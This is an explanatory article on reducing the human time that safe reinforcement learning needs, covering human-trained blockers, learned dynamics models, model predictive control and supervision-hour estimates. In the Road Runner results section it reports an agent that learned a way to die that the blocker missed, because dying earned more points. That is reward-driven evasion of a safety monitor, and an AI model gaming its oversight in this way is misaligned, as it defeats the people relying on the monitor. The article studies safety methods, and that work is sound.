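# Using learned models and human intervention to reduce the human time that safe reinforcement learning needs

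## Reinforcement learning, learned models and human intervention

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Its errors are harmless in a video game, but on a real robot, car or drone they can injure people or wreck equipment, and they are most likely early in training, before the agent has learned much. The simplest safeguard is a person who watches every step and blocks dangerous actions. That can work, but an agent may need millions of steps, and human supervision is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the same protection from fewer hours of watching. One way is to give the agent a learned model, a network that predicts what an action will do before the agent takes it.

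### A puck, a target and a forbidden zone

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests a safety method in a small simulated world that is useful for defining terms. A puck slides in two dimensions and has to reach a randomly placed target without entering a forbidden zone in the middle.

The *state* describes the present situation, which here consists of the puck's position, its velocity and the target's position. The *action* is the acceleration the agent applies in the next step. The *reward* is 100 when the puck reaches the target, −100 when it enters the forbidden zone (which also ends the attempt), and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

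A *Markov decision process* puts these pieces together. It consists of the possible states, the possible actions, a rule for which state follows which action (with probabilities, if chance plays a part), the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

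If γ is 0.99, reaching the target 30 steps later cuts the value of the 100 points to about 74. Discounting therefore favors reaching the target quickly, which will matter when the puck has to brake.

"Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything that helps to predict what comes next, which depends on how the designer describes the state. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a robot that receives only its current camera image. Two identical images can come from situations with different velocities, and so lead to different next states. Describing a puck only by its position causes the same problem, because a puck at rest beside the zone is safe, but if it is moving at full speed in the same spot, it may be too late to keep it out.

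### Why a large penalty does not keep the agent safe

A *model-free* agent learns only which actions have led to high reward. One common kind estimates the return for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the highest return it now estimates from the next state. Until the puck has touched the forbidden zone, these estimates don't distinguish the zone from the rest of the plane.

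Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, concluded that without prior knowledge, a model-free agent avoids a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. A neural network generalises, so a collision with the left edge of the zone may also teach the puck to avoid the right edge, but the first collision still has to happen. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the simplest form of this difficulty, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which an agent must choose between two untried actions, one unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad, with nothing to distinguish them in advance. Any agent can only guess unless it has information from somewhere other than its own trials.

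Raising the penalty from 100 to 10,000 makes the agent react more strongly to the first collision, but only after it has happened, so it does not supply that information. Still, a few early collisions might be tolerable if there were none afterwards.

Agents that use neural networks tend to keep causing disasters. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) traced this to the training data. Many agents learn from a store of recent experience. As an agent gets better at avoiding disasters, they drop out of the store, and later updates no longer keep the value estimates for those states low. The policy can then drift back towards them. Keeping all past experience does not help much, because disasters become a vanishing share of it. This is usually called catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to the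 loss of memory, not to danger.

Saunders and colleagues saw the effect in the Atari game Pong, where they made the bottom of the screen off limits. They set the penalty for going there 46 points above the best total score, so that it could never be worthwhile, but the agent kept going there at a low, steady rate. To find out why, they counted how often the agent attempted the forbidden move while a safeguard blocked it. The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode in normal training, and 0.079 when it kept learning but its choices were no longer random. The rate fell to 0.003 with learning switched off, and to zero with both learning and randomness off. This suggests that forgetting was the main cause. Freezing the network would prevent forgetting, but it would also stop the agent from improving.

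There is a sense in which a penalty *is* enough. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large it has to be. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. Suppose also that an agent past saving reaches an unsafe state within $H$ steps and then loses $C$ at every step for ever. A dangerous action earns at most $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and −$C$ from then on. A safe action earns at least $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe action always wins if

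$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and $H$ at 13, any penalty $C$ above about 0.14 is enough. But this result describes the best possible policy, and the agent must know where each action leads to compute that policy. A penalty this small would deter an agent that could foresee it, but a model-free agent cannot foresee it.

### Learning to predict the next state

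A *model-based* agent learns to predict how its environment responds to actions, and uses those predictions to choose what to do. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes world models, which capture how the environment evolves, from model-free methods, which learn the action that maximises return.

Training such a model is ordinary supervised learning. The agent acts for a while, at first at random, and the software records each transition: the state, the action and the state that followed. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, fitted a network $f$ to a set $D$ of such records by minimising the average squared error

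$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{D} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|(s_{t+1}-s_t) - f(s_t,a_t)\big\|^2.$$

The network predicts the *change* in state because successive states are so alike that a network could score well by copying its input. The researchers also rescaled the data so that positions and velocities counted equally. They then let the agent act on the model's predictions, added the new transitions to the records and retrained the network. This helps because an agent pursuing a goal reaches states that random actions seldom reach. Some models also predict the reward, such as the network in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019), which outputs both the next state and the immediate reward.

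This matters for safety because the agent can learn in an empty corner how the puck brakes, and the puck brakes the same way beside the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a model-based agent might learn this way which actions are catastrophic without trying any of them, much as chemists avoid certain substances that nobody has ever been exposed to.

The agent also has to learn which states are bad. Records from the empty corner teach it where it will be, but not that it should avoid being there. If a reward network has never seen a −100, nothing in its training data would lead it to predict one. Either an engineer has to write down the unsafe states beforehand, as Thomas and colleagues assume, or a human has to supply judgements. A learned model can therefore reduce how much the human has to teach, but some teaching is still needed.

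Model-based agents usually need much less experience than model-free ones. Nagabandi and colleagues needed under four hours of random-action data for each of their simulated robots, while model-free methods often need millions of samples. But their purely model-based agent did worse than model-free agents on benchmark tasks, because errors in its model limited its performance.

Those errors also grow with each step, since each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. Suppose the model gets the puck's change in velocity wrong by 0.0002 at every step, always in the same direction. The predicted position is off by about 0.018 after 13 steps and by about 0.07 after 26. In this example, doubling the look-ahead length (the number of future steps that the agent simulates) nearly quadruples the error. The error can be worse with a neural network, because the predicted states may become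 unlike anything in the training data.

### Choosing an action by random shooting

*Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model to choose actions. Its simplest form is random shooting, which *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva, 2026) still uses because it is simple. The agent draws random action sequences. Starting from the current state, it runs each sequence through the model one action at a time and adds up the predicted rewards. It executes only the first action of the sequence with the highest total, then observes the resulting state and repeats the process with new sequences.

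This example uses three sequences of four steps each. The puck is sliding towards the forbidden zone, and the target lies on the far side of the zone. In the simulated world above, almost every step earns 0, so most short sequences would tie. The example instead gives the puck a few points for progress in each step. The numbers are invented, and there is no discounting, for simplicity.

| Candidate sequence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
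|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate straight ahead | 3 | 4 | −100 | (over) | −93 |
| Brake, then go round | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Steer round at once | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The agent takes the first steering action of the third sequence and replans. An agent that maximized only the next reward would have accelerated.

Cutting the look-ahead length to two steps changes the totals to 7, 1 and 4, and the agent accelerates towards the zone. This is a disaster only if the puck can no longer stop one step later.

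Even when planning covers all four steps, an error in the model can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the accelerating puck will slip past the corner of the zone and earn 5 in each of the last two steps. That sequence then has the highest predicted total, 17, and is chosen. *RENEW* (2026) and other work call this model exploitation, because an agent that searches for high predicted rewards tends to find the places where the model errs in its favour. Replanning helps because each new plan starts from the puck's true position. The controller in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) can execute several actions before it replans, which saves computation but means acting for longer on an unchecked prediction.

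Random sampling may also miss every sequence that avoids the zone if there are only a handful of them. With four possible moves at each of ten steps, there are over a million sequences, and a thousand samples cover about 0.1% of them.

### Catastrophes and the human who blocks them

In this field, a *catastrophe* is an outcome that the human overseer finds unacceptable at any point, including the first minute of training. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a learning car, which is allowed to drive too slowly but not to hit a pedestrian. They let the overseer decide what counts as a catastrophe instead of defining it with a formula. For the puck, entering the forbidden zone is a catastrophe, while missing the target is just poor play.

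How early somebody has to act matters a great deal. The agent can avert a *local* catastrophe by changing the last action before it, but a *non-local* catastrophe needs a change many steps earlier. Xu and colleagues built one version of the puck for each, both with a top speed of 0.025. The first can change its velocity by 0.025 in a single step, so it can stop at the edge of the zone. The second can change its velocity by only 0.002 per step, so from top speed it needs 13 steps to stop and slides about 0.14 on the way. If it is heading straight for the zone at top speed from 0.1 away, braking will not stop it in time.

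Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself unsafe but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to an unsafe state. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time.

In an *intervention*, a human blocks an action, replaces it or takes over. To prevent a local catastrophe, the human only has to see that something bad is about to happen and needs no skill at the task. Non-local catastrophes are harder to prevent because the human also has to predict. A *blocker* is a classifier that learns from the human's decisions and then blocks dangerous actions in the human's place. In Saunders and colleagues' 2017 scheme, the blocker took over after a human had watched for about four hours.

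A blocker can wrongly stop a harmless action, which takes an option away from the agent, or let a dangerous one through. The second error, a *false negative*, may result in a catastrophe, so Prakash and colleagues put most weight on recall, the share of dangerous actions that the blocker catches. A blocker with 98% recall still misses ten of every 500 dangerous actions the agent attempts. Engineers can make the blocker stricter, but it will then stop more harmless actions too. The agent would learn nothing if the blocker stopped every action, even though recall would be perfect.

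A good test score may also go out of date. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those that the agent now meets, and here the agent's own learning causes it. Suppose the human watches while the puck still moves slowly and clumsily. Weeks later, the skilled puck comes round the corner at top speed, and the blocker's training data contains no examples of that.

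A learned model might reduce the human's hours by supplying better examples for the blocker, spotting non-local catastrophes that the human would otherwise have to foresee, or helping to get more out of each judgement. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) holds that in fully general environments no agent can guarantee its own safety without outside guidance. If that is right, the decision to remove the human has to rest on assumptions about the environment, evidence from tests, or some way for the agent to call the human back.

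## Having a human block dangerous actions, and estimating the hours it takes

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a person could block an agent's dangerous actions for the first few hours of training and then hand the job to a model trained to imitate those decisions. They used Atari games, where mistakes do no harm. The scheme prevented every catastrophe in two simple games, but they estimated that harder environments would require a person to watch for months or years.

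### From the human to the blocker

At each step, the agent proposes an action $a$ in the current state $s$, and the person checks it before it reaches the game. If the action looks safe, the person lets it through. If it would cause a catastrophe, the person sends a safe action $a^*$ to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward that $a^*$ earns.

Without the penalty, a rescue could teach the agent to repeat its mistake. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that starts to lose its grip on an object before a person takes over and completes the lift. If the learning algorithm credits the whole attempt with the success, it reinforces the action that made the rescue necessary.

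The software stores each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person blocked the action. Allowed actions are labeled too, so a few hours of watching produce thousands of labels even if the person rarely steps in.

The researchers then pause the game and train the blocker on these labels. In the Atari experiments, the blocker was a convolutional network, a kind of neural network suited to images. It took the screen and the proposed action as input and gave the action a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions the person would probably have blocked. The blocker stops every action that scores above a threshold. The researchers can start with a very low threshold, which causes many needless blocks, and then raise it until the agent can learn the game.

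The person stops intervening once the blocker does well on held-out labelled examples, although this test does not protect against distribution shift.

While the person is watching, the game has to run slowly enough for a human to react. After the handover it ran at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours, with the blocker checking every action. The scheme does not suit real tasks that are fast by nature. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders pointed out that even the safety driver of a self-driving car can struggle to notice a problem in time. But the person's task is simpler than the agent's, because checking whether an action is safe is often easier than working out the best one.

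### Results in three Atari games

The researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, and all three were local.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
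| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Saunders and Sastry personally supervised the agents for roughly four hours per game. Ideally, a blocker would also learn from the person which safe action to substitute, but they used the simple rules in the table instead. The Road Runner rule never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so the agent always had a move left, but a dangerous action would still go through if every available move were dangerous.

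After an initial period of blocking, the comparison agents received only penalties, and they kept causing catastrophes in all three games. The agents with a blocker also improved faster and scored higher, so constant blocking did not appear to make the games harder to learn. Space Invaders is a weaker test of penalties than the other two games, because the algorithm used for it cut every reward to +1 or −1, so no single penalty could outweigh the points from a whole game.

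The Pong blocker also worked with agents that were not used to train it. One had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden strip, and the blocker still stopped its every attempt. This is strong evidence that the blocker works across agents in Pong, but the danger in Pong depends on little more than how low the paddle is.

In Space Invaders, the handover cut the time a person spent watching by about 99%. The person labelled about 40,000 frames in four hours, and the agent needed five million frames to reach its final level of performance. Watching all of them at that rate would have taken 500 hours. In a 2018 conference version, Saunders and colleagues give 125 hours, but 125 is the number of four-hour sessions.

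Road Runner was harder for the blocker because an agent can score more by dying. The player runs away from a coyote and collects points. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of Level 1, where an agent can earn more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. During trial and error, the agent was therefore rewarded for any way of dying that the blocker failed to recognise.

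An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker missed this, probably because the position looked different from the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The results from the first 10 million frames gave little reason to expect this failure.

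Saunders and colleagues checked the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker for wrong labels. Correcting them took 20 minutes, about 7% of the original watching time. Retraining the blocker on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, a 95% reduction. The human's labeling mistakes had evidently caused many of the deaths that the first blocker failed to prevent. The new rate is still 100 deaths per million frames, which would be unacceptable if the deaths were real.

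### Why the blocker has to stay on

The Pong test described earlier suggests that an agent may still need a blocker after it has stopped causing catastrophes under one. The agent's attempts ceased completely only when the researchers switched off both learning and randomness. Even in an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability it assigned to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, so an inspection when the probability was low would have made the agent look safe.

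During normal training, the agent attempted actions that would have caused about one catastrophe every 80 episodes without the blocker. The researchers freeze the blocker after training it, so it cannot forget what it learned. In the 2020 interview, Saunders described a final stage in which the agent no longer proposes blocked actions and should be safe to deploy. The Pong results support this only if the agent has also stopped learning and exploring.

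Lipton and colleagues had proposed a different way to prevent forgetting, called intrinsic fear. A second network estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. Half of each of its training batches comes from a separate store of dangerous states that never empties. The algorithm then subtracts $\lambda F(s)$ from the value the agent learns for moving into state $s$, where $\lambda$ scales the penalty.

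With an accurate fear network and rewards between 0 and 1, intrinsic fear provably reduces performance only slightly. If the best policy spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in dangerous states, the agent loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ in average reward. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the loss is at most 0.01 per step. But states are added to the danger store only when a catastrophe happens, and the agent can still take a dangerous action. Intrinsic fear therefore helps with later catastrophes, while a human who blocks dangerous actions can also prevent the first.

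Forgetting is still a problem for newer algorithms. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks without letting it tip over a coffee mug. The task changed every two million steps, while the rule about the mug stayed the same. Constrained policy optimisation, a standard method that tries to keep safety violations under a set limit, had a burst of violations when the arm first moved from a tap to a button, and another when the button task returned. A method that penalised violations and protected the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks avoided these bursts, but it completed only 14% of tasks, compared with 85% for constrained policy optimisation. The arm may have had fewer chances to knock over the mug because it achieved so little, so the result does not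 show that the method solved forgetting.

A frozen blocker keeps what it has learned but cannot learn about dangers that appear later, as happened in Road Runner. Saunders and colleagues suggested bringing the human back for more sessions as the agent's behaviour changes. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders said that a complete handover might be impossible in many domains. If some situations arise only late in training, either the human has to watch throughout, or the agent has to detect new situations and call for help (covered in a later section).

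### A formula for the human's hours

How long does the human have to watch before the blocker is good enough? Let $t$ be the average time the person spends on one observation and $N_{\text{all}}$ the number of observations that the blocker needs for training. The total time is

$$C = t \times N_{\text{all}}.$$

Most observations are safe, and the blocker usually runs short of dangerous ones. Saunders and colleagues therefore split the number of observations into two factors. $N$ is the number of catastrophe examples that the blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to get through for each such example. An example here is an attempt, which the person blocks. Since $N_{\text{all}} = \rho \times N$,

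$$C = t \times \rho \times N.$$

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and 120 examples were enough:

$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ s} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

That is about 20,000 observations for 120 useful examples of danger. And $\rho$ was this low only because the agent was a beginner. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the forbidden strip, and $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken

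$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 111 \text{ days}$$

of watching round the clock, or well over a year of 40-hour weeks. Working faster would not help enough. Saunders and colleagues assumed that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation, and even at that speed the job would take 14 days and nights.

An agent that quickly learns to avoid danger can take up more of the human's time, because it rarely produces the examples needed to train a blocker. It still needs one, since even one dangerous attempt per 100,000 observations adds up to about 100 catastrophes over ten million frames.

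The researchers ran into this problem in Space Invaders. The agent starts on the left of the screen, below one of three barriers. When the person blocked it from shooting that barrier, it learned to stay to the left of it, where it received no penalties. For many episodes it never went under the middle or right-hand barrier, so the blocker would have had no examples of the agent shooting those. The researchers estimated that waiting for these examples would have taken about 70 hours of labelling. Instead, they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right, which reduced the labelling to about four hours.

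This case also shows that a single $\rho$ can be misleading. When there are several kinds of catastrophe, the person has to keep watching until there are enough examples of each, because danger on the left of the screen gives no information about danger on the right. The rarest kind therefore largely determines the total time.

One remedy is to make the agent look for danger early. Saunders and colleagues suggested agents that explore aggressively at the start or practise finding catastrophes in a simulation. Looking for danger in a real environment relies heavily on the human to block dangerous actions. If the person missed one dangerous action in a thousand, for example, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 120 attempts would be about 11%. The wrong labels in Road Runner suggest that human error is a practical concern.

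Fast learning can also save human time if the dangers are far from where the agent starts. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player can die by walking off a ledge, and the ledges are spread over many rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of 2017 might need 100 million frames to reach them all, which would take a person at least a year to watch. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the speed used for Pong, watching them would take about two and a half years. An agent that learned from less experience would reach the distant rooms sooner, so the human could finish sooner.

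The formula shows where the time goes, but it is less useful for planning because nobody knows $N$ in advance. The Road Runner blocker trained on 20,000 frames, about as many as the Pong blocker. That was enough to prevent every catastrophe in Pong but not nearly enough in Road Runner, where the agent can die in more ways.

### Four measures of human time

$C$ measures the hours a person spends watching. Other papers measure human effort differently. Four measures are common, and they give very different numbers for the Pong experiment.

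| Measure | What it counts | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Labels given | Human decisions that the software stores for training | About 20,000 |
| Hours spent watching | Time in which the person must be ready to step in | About 4.4 |
| Steps under human control | Steps on which the person's action replaces the agent's | About 120 |
| Queries answered | Times the software asks the person for a judgement | 0 |

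A method can reduce the time a person spends in control without reducing the time they spend watching. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, taught a simulated drone to land on a platform. Four people first demonstrated the landing, then let the drone fly and took over when it went wrong. On average, this needed 32% fewer human-controlled samples than demonstrations alone, and the drone landed successfully more often. After 20 episodes, people had provided about 1,570 samples, or about two and a half minutes of control at the drone's rate of 10.5 actions a second. But a person still had to watch all of every flight, which Goecks and colleagues list as a limitation.

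The choice of measure can change the result of a comparison. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) compared two ways of teaching an agent in a driving simulator. In one, the expert decided when to take over, and did so on about 400 of 2,000 steps. In the other, the software decided when to ask for help, and the expert was involved in about 1,900 of 7,700 steps. The second method used nearly five times as many steps of expert control. However, both methods needed the expert's attention for about the same number of steps, because an expert who decides when to take over has to watch all 2,000. The agent that asked for help learned to drive better, completing 82% of its test drives, compared with 62% for the other agent.

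That result is less favourable than it looks, for two reasons. Nobody was watching during the other 5,800 steps, so nobody could have blocked a catastrophe then. Cai and colleagues also used trained networks in place of human experts. A network can take over the driving instantly, but a person who has looked away needs time to understand the road again. If the questions come every few seconds, the person can't do much else in between, so the method doesn't really save those hours.

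Robotics papers often report the intervention rate, the share of steps under human control. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), real robots mastered nearly all their tasks within 1 to 2.5 hours, and the rate fell as training went on. The falling rate is good evidence that the robots were improving, but it doesn't show that the operator could leave. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that such systems generally rely on the operator to keep watching and to judge when to step in. It gives those decisions to a learned intervention agent, similar to the blocker, but keeps a human on standby to take over.

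Reporting the intervention rate and the training time separately is more informative. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports both. Its method cut average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes, and the intervention rate also fell faster. If the operator watches throughout, this saves about 18 minutes of their time. Watching time matters for safety as well as cost, because people get tired. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the need for constant vigilance limits how long and how widely anyone can train robots this way.

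Some human work falls outside all four measures. Luo and colleagues distinguish the effort of controlling a robot, teaching it, and checking that the safeguards work, and they warn that total oversight can grow even as takeovers become rarer. Checking includes the 20 minutes of label correction in Road Runner, as well as choosing the threshold and studying videos of the agent's deaths. The formula for $C$ omits all of this work.

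### Which terms a learned model could lower

$t$ has the least room for improvement of the three terms in the formula. Cutting it from 0.8 seconds to the assumed minimum of 0.1 would make the work only eight times faster. A learned model might make the decision easier by showing the person where an action is likely to lead, but looking at the prediction would also take time.

A model could lower $N$ by giving the blocker a prediction of the next state. A blocker that receives only the screen has to learn from examples which combinations of position and action end badly. With the prediction as well, it might need fewer examples, since many different actions lead to the same bad outcome.

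The largest possible saving is in $\rho$, which differed by a factor of 600 between the beginner and the careful agent in Pong. Software with a learned model could search for action sequences that lead towards danger and show those to the person, or skip the long stretches in which nothing dangerous is within reach. Skipping immediately reduces the number of labels, but it reduces the hours of watching only if the person can safely leave during the skipped stretches, which requires the model to predict correctly where the danger is.

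Saunders and colleagues did not test their own, more ambitious suggestion that a model-based agent might avoid dangers it has never tried.

A learned model can also increase the human time needed. Model-based agents learn from less experience, so they may stop attempting catastrophes sooner, which would raise $\rho$ as it did in Pong. Whether the model saves human time overall depends on how the agent collects the blocker's examples. Prakash and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a hybrid method that uses a learned model at the start of training.

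## Starting training with a learned model of the environment

In 2019, Prakash and colleagues combined a human-trained blocker with a learned model that chose the agent's actions early in training. In two small gridworlds, their agent caused about a seventh as many catastrophes as a model-free agent with a blocker. But the two agents differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the model. It also doesn't show how much human time the method saves.

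### From planner to policy

The method builds on work by Nagabandi and colleagues, whose model-based agents learned quickly but stopped improving early. Their simulated hopper managed two or three hops after about 10,000 steps but got no better, because its planner looked only a short way ahead and the reward was mostly for forward speed. Model-free agents eventually performed better, so the researchers used the planner to give a model-free agent a head start.

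They first let the MPC controller act and recorded each state $s$ with the action $a$ it chose. They then trained a policy network $\mu$ to copy those choices, by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{(s,a)} \big\|a-\mu(s)\big\|^2.$$

Training the network to copy the planner is called behaviour cloning. Small copying errors take the agent to states the planner never visited, where the network has no examples to copy. To correct this, the researchers used a procedure called DAgger. They let the network act, ran the planner in each state the agent reached, and retrained the network on the planner's actions. DAgger is tedious when a person has to label the states, but a planner can label as many as necessary.

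Finally, a model-free algorithm improved the copied policy by trial and error. On four simulated robots, this combination needed between a third and a fifth of the experience that the same algorithm needed when starting from scratch. The experiments measured learning speed but not the number of falls.

Researchers still start policies this way. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2026) clones actions from a reference trajectory and adds noisy copies of each reference state, so that the policy also trains on slightly wrong positions. But each copy keeps the original action, so the policy does not learn how to recover. This matters for safety because a policy cloned from routes that stay far from danger has not practised turning back when it gets close.

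### The 2019 procedure

Prakash and colleagues added a human and a blocker to this scheme. One training run lasted 1,200 episodes. Taking their description literally, it went as follows:

| Episodes | What chose the actions | Who could block them | What the data trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | Chance | The human, for up to 1,000 steps | The dynamics model and the blocker |
| 26–50 | Chance | The blocker | The dynamics model |
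| 51–200 | MPC with random shooting | The blocker | The dynamics model and, from successful episodes, the starting policy |
| 201–1,200 | The policy network | The blocker | The policy network |

The human watched through a web interface, and whenever they blocked an action, the agent had to pick another. During the MPC phase, the software saved every trajectory that reached the goal, and the researchers used these to initialise the policy network. Unlike Nagabandi and colleagues, they do not describe any step in which the planner corrected this network.

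The last 1,000 episodes used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm. After an episode, it adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, $G_t$ is the return that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Actions that preceded a high return become more likely. An agent that never reaches the goal has no high returns to learn from, which is why a few successful examples at the start can help so much.

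Prakash and colleagues do not say whether the software recorded blocked actions with a penalty. Without those records, the dynamics model would have had no examples of a catastrophe, because the agent never experiences one while the human blocks every dangerous action. The planner would then have had little basis for avoiding danger at first and would have depended on the blocker to stop it.

### Results in two gridworlds

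The smaller test was a four-by-four grid. The agent moved up, down, left or right and had to reach a goal without stepping into fire. The other was Island Navigation, from the set of safety tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). A robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and entering the water ends the episode. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each step subtracts one point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

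Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents on the island for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, even though the environment supplied the agent's distance from the water at every step. Prakash and colleagues gave their agent a 32-by-32-pixel picture of the island, and their dynamics model had to predict the next picture and the reward.

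They compared their hybrid agent with one that used REINFORCE from the first episode, each with and without a blocker. These are the catastrophes over the whole of training:

| Environment | Agent | Without a blocker | With a blocker | Reduction with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | Policy gradient only | 162 | 54 | 67% |
| 4×4 grid | Hybrid | 49 | 7 | 86% |
| Island Navigation | Policy gradient only | 188 | 157 | 16% |
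| Island Navigation | Hybrid | 100 | 22 | 78% |

The hybrid agent was safer in every comparison and reached the maximum reward in both environments, while the policy-gradient agent reached it in neither. That makes the policy-gradient agent a rather weak baseline. An agent that has not mastered a 16-cell grid after 1,200 episodes will keep entering the fire, and a better model-free algorithm might have narrowed the gap. Prakash and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated each run, so it is hard to know how much of the difference was luck, although luck alone is unlikely to explain 22 against 157.

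### Half the labels for about the same blocker

The researchers also tested the blockers separately on Island Navigation. They trained one on data from the model-based system and one on data from the model-free agent, with four amounts of human labelling. *Accuracy* is the share of all test cases in which the blocker agreed with the human. *Precision* is the share of its blocks that were justified. Recall, as before, is the share of dangers it caught.

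| Labelled steps | Model-based: accuracy | Precision | Recall | Model-free: accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 69.4% | 100% | 57% | 53% | 98% |
| 750 | 85% | 80% | 92% | 55% | 52% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 81% | 100% | 78% | 70% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 78% | 100% |
| Mean | 88% | 82.6% | 98% | 69% | 63.3% | 98.5% |

In the table by Prakash and colleagues, mean recall is 98% for the model-based blocker and 98.5% for the model-free blocker, which contradicts their statement that the model-based blocker had higher recall on average. The difference of half a percentage point is too small to show that the model-free blocker was better, but the table doesn't support their claim that the model-based one was.

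This matters because recall directly shows what share of dangerous actions a blocker misses. Accuracy can hide this, because two blockers can both be 90% accurate when one's only errors are blocking safe actions and the other misses a fifth of all dangerous ones.

However, recall is only informative alongside the other scores. With 2,000 labels, the model-free blocker missed no dangerous actions, so its 14% error rate came entirely from needless blocks. These made up 22% of its blocks, so it must have blocked about 64% of the test cases, and about 50% of all test cases were dangerous. A blocker that stopped everything would therefore have scored 50% for accuracy and 100% for recall. With 750 labels, the model-free blocker also had 100% recall, but its accuracy was only 55% because it stopped roughly nine in ten safe actions.

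Model-based data seems to roughly halve the number of labels needed for a blocker of similar quality. The best evidence comes from comparing blockers that caught every danger. The model-based blocker, trained on 1,000 labels, stopped about 22% of safe actions, while the model-free blocker, trained on 2,000, stopped about 28%. Similarly, 500 model-based labels gave the same accuracy as 1,000 model-free ones, with slightly better recall.

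A perfect test score did not prevent catastrophes in training. In the four-way comparison, which used blockers trained on 1,000 labels, the model-based blocker had 100% recall on the held-out cases, but the hybrid agent still entered the water 22 times. Either the test had too few dangerous cases to reveal rare mistakes, or the agent later met situations unlike those in the test. Recall also fell to 92% at 750 labels, between two perfect scores, which is another sign that these figures are unstable.

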